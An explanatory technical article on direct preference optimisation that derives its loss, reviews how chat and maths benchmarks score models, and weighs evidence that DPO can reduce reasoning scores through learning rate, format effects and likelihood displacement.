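# Weaknesses of direct preference optimisation: reasoning loss, noisy labels and dataset size

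## What does direct preference optimisation do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, has one prompt and two answers. A person or another model has labelled one answer (the chosen answer) as better than the other (the rejected answer). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A recent textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), still gives DPO its own chapter.

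Researchers have since reported three weaknesses. DPO can lower a model's ability to reason through several steps even as its chat answers improve. Wrong preference labels can train the model to favour worse answers. The results also depend on how many preference pairs are used and which ones. All three weaknesses are easier to understand from the loss function.

### The older route

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. Training on web text produces a model that continues text plausibly but doesn't necessarily answer questions well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage method OpenAI used to address this in its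 InstructGPT models.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce example answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that labellers would prefer. The third stage was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the language model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its SFT version, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

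Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But scores fell on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation, so the worry that preference training damages other abilities predates DPO. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the last stage.

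The practical complaint about this route was that it is complex, because it involves training several models and sampling new answers throughout the last stage. DPO keeps the SFT stage and replaces the other two with one classification loss on a fixed set of preference pairs.

### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective of the reinforcement learning stage. Let x be a prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. The aim is to find the π that maximises

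$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the trained model's answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that the reference model considered unlikely. The factor β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

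The problem has an exact solution. Write the KL term out and divide everything by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it turns into a factor exp(r/β) multiplying π_ref. Divide that product by its sum over all answers, Z(x), and it becomes a proper probability distribution. What is left to minimise is the KL divergence between π and this distribution, plus a term that π does not affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is

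$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 0.1, but only about 1.1 when β = 1.

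The formula is of little direct use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt and even estimating it is expensive. The trick in DPO is to solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

On this reading, every model is optimal for some reward, and comparing the model with its reference recovers that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The first term on the right-hand side, computed for the model being trained, is called the implicit reward.

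To connect rewards with labels, the derivation uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 tool from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give an even chance. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, and this is what makes the whole approach feasible: Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. Call the chosen answer y_w and the rejected one y_l (for "win" and "lose"). If r_w and r_l are their implicit rewards, the margin m is the difference between them:

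$$m=r_w-r_l,\qquad r_i=\beta\left(\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\right)\quad\text{for } i=w,\,l$$

The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed label under Bradley-Terry, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right]$$

That is the entire method. Training needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from each model, and samples no new answers.

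### What one training step changes

The gradient shows how a step moves the model's parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight σ(−m) sets the size of both changes. Training normally starts with the model equal to its reference, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the weight approaches 0 and the pair has little further effect. If the model ranks a pair wrongly, the weight rises towards 1. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because when they raised one probability and lowered the other without it, the model degenerated,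 and some of its summaries of Reddit posts came out as the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

Take β = 0.1 and a single pair with these log-probabilities:

| | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −42 | −50 | −8 | −0.8 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0. The loss is −log σ(1.0), or about 0.313, down from 0.693 at the start of training, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.27. If the label were reversed, the margin would be −1.0, the loss about 1.313 and the weight about 0.73.

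Most of the margin in this example comes from the rejected answer, which is now about 3,000 times less probable than before training, while the chosen answer is about 7 times more probable. The loss depends only on the difference, so trained log-probabilities of −45 and −57 would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen answer would then be less probable than before training. This effect is called likelihood displacement.

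A larger β tends to keep the model closer to the reference model. In the derivation, it increases the penalty for departing from the reference model. In the loss, it multiplies the log-ratios, so a smaller change in probabilities is enough to make the loss small. If β were 0.5 in the example, with the same four log-probabilities, the margin would be 5 and the loss and weight would both be about 0.007, so this pair would have almost stopped changing the model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and reported that they had barely tuned it.

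DPO never measures the KL divergence during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. The loss therefore contains probabilities only for the answers in the pairs, whereas the penalty in the original objective covers everything the model might write.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The equivalence between DPO and the older objective is exact on paper, but it holds under assumptions that real data meet only partly.

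One assumption behind DPO is that preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, some labels favour the answer with the lower reward, and this happens more often when the two rewards are close. A labeller who misreads the question, or a scoring model that gives higher scores to long answers, makes errors that do not depend on the reward gap in this way. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they considered quite high for such a complex task. The form of DPO's gradient makes label errors a more pressing problem, because a mislabelled pair that the model ranks correctly gets the same large weight as a correctly labelled pair that the model ranks wrongly. This raises the question of how wrong labels affect DPO and whether changing the loss can limit the harm.

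DPO also needs pairs that represent the answers that matter. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, both answers in each pair come from the reference model, so the comparisons concern things the model would write. They note that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets, whose answers often come from other models. Where the original SFT model is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. The derivation does not specify how many pairs DPO needs or where they should come from, and it puts no limit on how large the margins on those pairs can grow.

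The DPO assumption most relevant to reasoning is that one label covers a whole answer. A rejected solution to a maths problem may have nine correct lines and one wrong one. The loss lowers the log-probability of the whole solution, and the label doesn't identify the wrong line. DPO inherited this assumption, since the InstructGPT reward model also gave one number per complete answer. A single label may be a fair summary of a chat reply, where quality is spread over the text, but it is much cruder for a chain of steps. This is one reason to ask how DPO could make correct reasoning less probable.

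### How researchers score the results

The original experiments could not have revealed a loss of reasoning ability. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, using three tasks: continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarising Reddit posts and replying to single-turn chat prompts. None of these tasks involves working through several steps to an answer that is right or wrong. Later work uses a wider set of benchmarks, and much of the argument over DPO depends on what each benchmark measures.

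Researchers usually measure chat quality by having another language model grade the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. GPT-4 grades the answers, and papers on DPO usually quote the average score on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. It graded maths poorly, though. In a test on ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases; giving it a reference solution cut that to 3. MT-Bench includes maths and reasoning questions, but its average score is weak evidence of ability in either.

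AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the tested model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the two answers. The score is a win rate, the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that answer length can change this score substantially. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The paper's correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. With this correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with votes by human users on the Chatbot Arena site rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If only the raw win rate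 improves, the gain may come from longer answers.

IFEval is a stricter test of instruction-following and needs no judge. Its 541 prompts, written by Zhou, Lu and colleagues for *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden keyword or output in JSON format. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer obeys every instruction, while instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions obeyed. Each has a strict version and a loose one that allows for things like stray asterisks or an introductory line, which makes four scores. GPT-4's scores on the same answers ranged from 76.9% to 85.4%. Some papers, among them *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), report the average of all four, so IFEval figures from two papers may not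 be comparable.

Reasoning benchmarks mostly check the final answer. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has 8,500 grade-school word problems that are conceptually simple but require several steps. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), is harder. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, and answers are normalised in form and then scored by exact match. Neither score depends directly on tone or length, which is a great advantage over using a judge. However, a solution with a faulty step still counts as correct if its final answer happens to be right.

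Papers also define "reasoning" differently. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) use the word only for seven benchmarks of common-sense, logical and causal judgement, and list GSM8K separately as mathematics. They trained one copy of an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with further SFT and another with DPO. The DPO copy scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (7.51 against 7.47) and on the seven reasoning benchmarks (an average of 70.3 against 69.3), but four points lower on GSM8K (33.6% against 37.7%). They trained the two copies on different datasets, so the gap on GSM8K can't be attributed to DPO alone.

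## Does DPO reduce a model's reasoning ability?

It can, but often it doesn't. In four studies from 2024 to 2026, DPO on pairs that were not about maths changed GSM8K accuracy by between -19 and +6 points. In two cases, teams that trained the same base model on the same public dataset got changes in opposite directions. All the large losses were in models from 2023 and 2024. The newer models changed by about two points either way, which is close to measurement noise. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, by contrast, tends to raise maths scores. Part of the reported loss probably comes from how a model writes its answer rather than how well it reasons, but these studies don't measure how much.

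### Losses after training on chat pairs

The fullest early evidence of a loss in reasoning ability is in an appendix to *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which proposed a rival to DPO that needs no reference model. The method scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a set amount. Meng, Xia and Chen compared it with DPO and seven other methods by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from four starting points.

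Two of these were base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The team ran SFT on both using UltraChat, a collection of 200,000 synthetic conversations, and then trained them on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 63,000 chat pairs. The other two were the instruction-tuned versions Mistral and Meta had released. For these, the team sampled five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and used PairRM, a small scoring model, to pick the best and worst as the chosen and rejected answers.

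The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, both in per cent.

| Starting model | GSM8K: before | DPO | SimPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
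| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

DPO improved the chat score in all four cases, by 7 to 14 points. Its effect on maths ranged from no change on Mistral-7B-Instruct to a loss of 18.9 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SimPO produced higher chat scores than DPO but did no better on maths overall. The largest maths loss occurred with on-policy pairs, which are made from the model's own answers, so using such pairs is not enough to prevent a loss in maths.

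Better labels helped a little. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct again using labels from ArmoRM, a stronger scoring model than PairRM, and DPO reached 48.2% on AlpacaEval and 54.5% on GSM8K. The chat score improved, and the model regained about a quarter of the GSM8K accuracy it had first lost, but it was still 14 points worse at maths than before DPO.

An average across benchmarks can hide these results. The team also ran five other benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. DPO raised scores on ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending to a passage) in all four cases. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, changed by less than two points. For Llama-3-8B after SFT, the average of the six benchmarks therefore rose from 62.3 to 63.5, even though GSM8K fell by almost 8 points. Some papers count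 ARC and HellaSwag as reasoning tests, and a reader who does the same could conclude from these models that DPO improves reasoning.

### The same pairs, the opposite result

Like Meng's team, Saeidi and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model with SFT on UltraChat and trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. Its GSM8K score rose from 26.8% to 30.6%, while MMLU slipped from 60.9% to 59.9%. The four-point GSM8K deficit described earlier came from another part of their study, which used an instruction-tuned model.

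Their average score on seven reasoning benchmarks also rose slightly, from 66.09 after SFT to 68.29 after DPO. The paper's table gives the DPO average as 65.64, which would be a small fall, but that doesn't match the seven scores in the row. (The same figure is the DPO average in a different table, so it looks like a copying error.) Most of the two-point gain has little to do with multi-step reasoning, because it comes from a single test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, where the score rose from 61.8 to 72.3.

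They also tried DPO directly on the pretrained model, without SFT. This model did badly as a chatbot but scored 36.0% on GSM8K, well above both the SFT model and the model trained with SFT followed by DPO. The "before" score in these comparisons comes from the SFT model, not the pretrained model. SFT on chat data may already have lowered that score, and DPO after SFT can recover some of the loss.

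The second contradiction is sharper because *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used the SimPO study's training setup on Llama-3-8B, with the same two datasets. Qu's team saw GSM8K rise from 49.2% to 55.0% after DPO, whereas Meng's team had seen it fall from 46.3% to 38.7% in the SimPO study. The chat gains on AlpacaEval were almost the same, from 6.2% to 18.2% in the first study and from 6.8% to 19.2% in the second. So the chat gain alone doesn't explain the maths loss in the first study.

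Sampling error is too small to explain the disagreement. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The second figure should be somewhat smaller in practice because both models answer the same problems. The fall of 7.7 points and the rise of 5.8 points are both well beyond what sampling error would produce.

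The two papers' results also differ for other methods. ORPO, which combines an SFT loss with a preference term, was the only method that Meng and colleagues singled out for largely keeping its maths performance, and it scored above SFT on both base models. In Qu's experiments it fell below SFT on both models, from 82.2% to 67.5% in the worse case. A ranking of methods by how well they preserve maths performance, based on either paper alone, would not hold in the other.

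The difference in results could come from training or scoring. Qu and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.01, while Meng's team searched learning rates up to twice that size and β values from 0.01 to 0.1. Qu's team also ran the checkpoints released with the SimPO study through their own evaluation and got "highly similar results", but the wording doesn't make clear what the results were similar to. If they matched the scores Meng's team had published, the evaluation is sound and training must explain the difference. If they matched the scores of Qu's own models, the original evaluation is suspect.

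LSC-DPO itself is not the reason for the gain. The method tries to hold the weight σ(−m) near a target, instead of letting it shrink as the margins grow, by adjusting β after each training step:

$$\beta_{k+1}=\beta_k\exp\left(-\eta\,(\bar m_k-m^*)\right)$$

Here m̄ₖ is the average margin in batch k, m* is the target margin and η sets how fast β changes. If the average margin is 0.6, the target is 0.4 and η = 0.1, β shrinks by 2%, which lowers the next margins. If the average margin is below the target, β grows. On Llama-3-8B the method scored 22.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.2% for plain DPO, but its GSM8K score was 54.0%, a point below plain DPO's. Both methods preserved the model's maths ability, so the explanation must be something they shared.

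### How hard the training pushes

The best clue to the cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users complained that performance had dropped on benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU. The team retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at several learning rates and tested the resulting models with ZeroEval, an evaluation suite that doesn't include worked examples in its prompts.

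| Model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The trade-off is very uneven. At the middle setting, the model had two thirds of the chat gain and had lost 1.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling the learning rate added another 9 points on AlpacaEval but lowered the GSM8K score by almost 20. The released model was the one in the last row. A developer who chooses settings by chat score alone will choose the same one, and will find the loss in reasoning only by testing for it.

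These runs used SimPO, not DPO, so they don't prove that a lower learning rate would have prevented the DPO models' losses. It seems likely, though, since the two methods caused similar losses on this model when Meng's team tuned each separately.

β matters in a similar way. In Qu's experiments on Llama-3-8B, plain DPO scored 19.2% on AlpacaEval with β = 0.01, 8.7% with β = 0.1 and 6.6% with β = 0.8, against 6.8% for the SFT model. With a large β, DPO had barely changed the model's chat behaviour at all. A report that DPO did no harm to reasoning therefore means little without a chat score from the same run to show that DPO did something.

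A high learning rate doesn't always cause a reasoning loss, either. Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned model, again with the model's own answers and ArmoRM's labels. DPO raised its AlpacaEval score from 51.1% to 67.8%, and its GSM8K score went from 87.4% to 88.5%. SimPO runs at three learning rates, the highest of which had damaged Llama 3, all scored between 87.4% and 88.3% on GSM8K. The team suspected an underlying difference between the two model families, but nobody in these studies has identified it.

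### Results on newer models

Later results look more like Gemma's than Llama 3's. Qu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 base model from Alibaba, with SFT followed by DPO. Its score rose from 82.2% to 84.5% on GSM8K and from 8.5% to 17.2% on AlpacaEval.

*RoadMapper* (2026) reports a small loss on a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-32B, after training on much narrower data. Its system uses several language-model agents to write step-by-step plans for research problems, and one of the agents grades the plans. To train the grader, the team had Qwen3-32B write ten evaluations of each plan, and seven experts voted on them. The evaluation with the most votes became the chosen answer and the runner-up became the rejected one, because the team expected a close second to teach finer distinctions than an obviously bad evaluation. A few dozen pairs that corrected formatting errors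 brought the total to 818.

The team then checked whether the training had damaged the model's general abilities:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| MBPP (basic Python programming) | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| LiveBench, reasoning section | 83.5 | 85.5 |

The fall on MATH-500 amounts to three problems. On the standard GSM8K test set, the other fall would be about 23 problems out of 1,319, or 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between two scores near 80% is about 1.6 points. The paper suggests that DPO may have made the model's reasoning paths too uniform, but a change this small hardly needs an explanation. The same goes for the gains, including the one in code. Training was also short, with two passes over the pairs in batches of 16, or roughly 100 steps.

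The three newer or stronger models (counting Gemma 2) show no sign of a large loss, but the evidence is limited. Each has a single DPO score on GSM8K, with no repeated training runs to show how much the score varies by chance. The 18.9-point loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is far too big to be noise, but it is the most extreme result in the set and shouldn't be treated as typical of DPO.

### Pairs made from right and wrong solutions

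The preference labels discussed so far concerned the quality of chat answers or evaluations, but preference pairs can also teach reasoning directly. Researchers usually take problems with known answers, sample several solutions to each from the model, check the final answers automatically and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. The label then carries a verifiable reward, because it is based on whether each final answer is correct.

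Training on such pairs has raised maths scores. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Li and Lu, 2024) alternated DPO on such pairs with SFT on the model's own correct solutions, and reported better results than self-training without DPO. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang and colleagues, 2024) raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's GSM8K score from 55.6% to 81.6% over several rounds, though it added an NLL term to the DPO loss.

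These gains rule out the claim that DPO's loss is inherently bad for reasoning, but they don't show that DPO on chat pairs is harmless. The training problems resemble the test problems, so one would expect some improvement from practice, and both methods include a component that directly raises the probability of correct solutions. Maths pairs also carry their own risk. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO struggled with pairs that differ in a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" against "2 + 2 = 5".

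### Lost reasoning or lost format?

A GSM8K score depends on whether the model solves the problem and whether the scoring program can find the numerical answer in the model's text. Stricter versions of the program accept the number only in a prescribed form. The leaderboard version of the test puts five worked examples in the prompt, partly to show the model that form. A model that has learned to write friendly, well-structured chat answers may solve the problem but get no credit because it doesn't follow the format of the examples.

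The other five leaderboard benchmarks don't have this weakness, because they compare the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed list of options and never require it to write anything. GSM8K is the only one of the six that requires a written solution, and it's the one where DPO hurt performance. That pattern could equally reflect a loss of multi-step reasoning or a loss of the expected answer format. Meng and colleagues list a mismatch of chat templates (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) among the possible causes.

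The scoring procedure can change a model's GSM8K result by about 10 points. Before any preference training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% on the leaderboard version of GSM8K and 78.5% on the same problems under ZeroEval. The figures for Qwen3-32B are odd in the same way. It scored 88.4% on competition problems but only 79.8% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain the lower score.

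MMLU allows a more direct comparison, because Meng's team tested the SimPO model with the high learning rate in both ways. Its score fell only from 67.1% to 66.5% on the leaderboard version, which is scored from the model's probabilities, but from 61.7% to 54.9% on ZeroEval, where the model has to write out an answer. The model apparently still had the knowledge but did worse when it had to produce text. That text includes the reasoning that leads to the answer, so the results don't settle whether the model lost reasoning ability or something else it needs to write answers.

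Format can't easily explain another result, from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problem-solving questions on which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. In the original SimPO study, which used a GPT-4 Turbo model as the judge, the Llama-3-8B model scored 3.3% after SFT and 15.9% after DPO. OpenAI later retired that judge, so Qu and colleagues rescored the released checkpoints with GPT-4.1. The SFT model got 26.4% and the DPO model got 16.3%. On a newer and harder version of the benchmark, the scores were 9.2% and 2.3%. All the other preference-trained checkpoints also scored below the SFT model.

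A judge that reads the whole answer doesn't need to find a number in a particular place, so this looks like a real decline in the quality of technical answers. The result also casts doubt on the "chat gain" in these models, since at least some of it depended on who was judging. Qu's team caution that the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. That's fair for the absolute scores, which shifted enormously, but the comparison between SFT and DPO under the same new judge is harder to dismiss.

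The evidence therefore supports both explanations for the Llama 3 losses, but we can't tell from the published scores how much each one accounts for. An experiment to separate them is missing, though it would take little work. It would score the solutions a model wrote before and after DPO twice, once with a strict rule for finding the answer and once with a lenient one. If the loss disappears under the lenient rule, the model still reasons as well as it did before and has only stopped following the expected format.

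## Why can DPO make correct reasoning less probable?

The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. If the chosen answer is a correct solution to a maths problem, the model becomes less likely to write that solution. Several papers explain how this happens, and their explanations are mostly consistent. It is much less clear that this loss of probability explains the falls in GSM8K accuracy. In one experiment on maths pairs, models improved most in the only condition where the correct solutions had become less probable.

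### A lower loss with a less probable answer

In the earlier example, the reference model gives log-probabilities of −40 (chosen) and −42 (rejected), with β = 0.1. The chosen answer became more probable there, and the loss was 0.313. If training instead moves the log-probabilities to −45 and −60, the log-ratios are −5 and −18, so the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 18) = 1.3 and the loss is lower, at about 0.241, although the chosen answer has become about 148 times less probable. The loss is low only because the rejected answer's probability has fallen much further, by a factor of about 66 million.

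Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Across a dataset, it means that the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls. Other teams had already seen this, including Pang and colleagues in their work on reasoning. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

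The effect of a 148-fold drop in an answer's probability depends on how the drop is spread across its tokens. If each token in a 100-token answer loses about 5% of its probability, what the model writes may hardly change. But if the whole drop falls on one token, that token's probability can fall from 90% to 0.6%, and the model will almost never take that step again. The log-probability of the whole answer is the same in both cases.

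### Why both answers can fall together

The two answers share the model's parameters, so a step that makes one less probable often does the same to the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. After one small training step, these log-probabilities change by approximately

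$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\left(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where C is the learning rate times β times the weight σ(−m). The dot product g_w · g_l is large when a change that raises one answer also raises the other.

Suppose ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and the dot product is 5. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by −C and the rejected answer's by −4C. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 3C, so the loss goes down. The chosen answer's log-probability would rise only if the dot product were below 4. If the chosen answer had the larger gradient, both log-probabilities could rise, which is a problem when the rejected answer is unsafe. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient. When they trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on Reddit summaries,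 both log-probabilities tended to fall.

They also analysed the case where two answers differ in a single token. The text before that token is identical, so its contribution cancels. DPO makes the chosen token more probable but tends to make the shared text after it less probable. The longer this shared ending is, the more probability the chosen answer loses.

The result for the shared ending assumes that the model gives the later words a higher probability after the chosen token than after the rejected one. For example, a later word might have a probability of 0.9 after the chosen token and 0.7 after the rejected one. A training step moves a word's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to 1 minus the word's probability. The chosen answer therefore pushes the logit up in proportion to 0.1, and the rejected answer pushes it down in proportion to 0.3.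 In the simplified model behind the proof, both pushes act on the same logit, so the word becomes less probable.

A small experiment in which GPT-2 had to name the sentiment of a tweet matched the theory. DPO made the correct answer more probable when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". The correct answer became less probable when both answers continued with "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

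Razin and colleagues found a way to predict displacement before training. For each token, a language model computes a vector called a hidden state, from which it predicts that token. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H_l the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer above, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen answer will become less probable. To test this, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. They then trained three models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each subset separately. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in subsets with higher scores,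 and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets.

Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement in the same test. This limits what the single-token proof can explain. The two chat answers in a pair seldom differ by only one word, and they can share little text even when their hidden states point in similar directions.

### Where the lost probability goes

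Probabilities sum to 1, so if both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin and colleagues showed this in a simple setting, where the model responded to a statement with a single token for agreement or disagreement. They briefly trained each model with SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt.

Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless because the probability moved mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes". But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely.

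The second result makes more sense with some geometry. A model gives each token in its vocabulary a vector, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Here is an invented example with two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit |
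|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −4 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 |

The direction of movement is "No" minus "Never", or (1, −1). "No" loses 2 and "Never" loses 4, so the margin between them grows as intended. But "Yes" gains, because "Never" is the more strongly negative word and moving away from it means moving towards agreement. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which counteracts the loss for "No", and displacement occurs when this effect is too weak.

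Yuan and colleagues proved that DPO on single-token answers makes the chosen answer more probable if the hidden states stay fixed. Full training changes the hidden states, so this doesn't contradict their proof.

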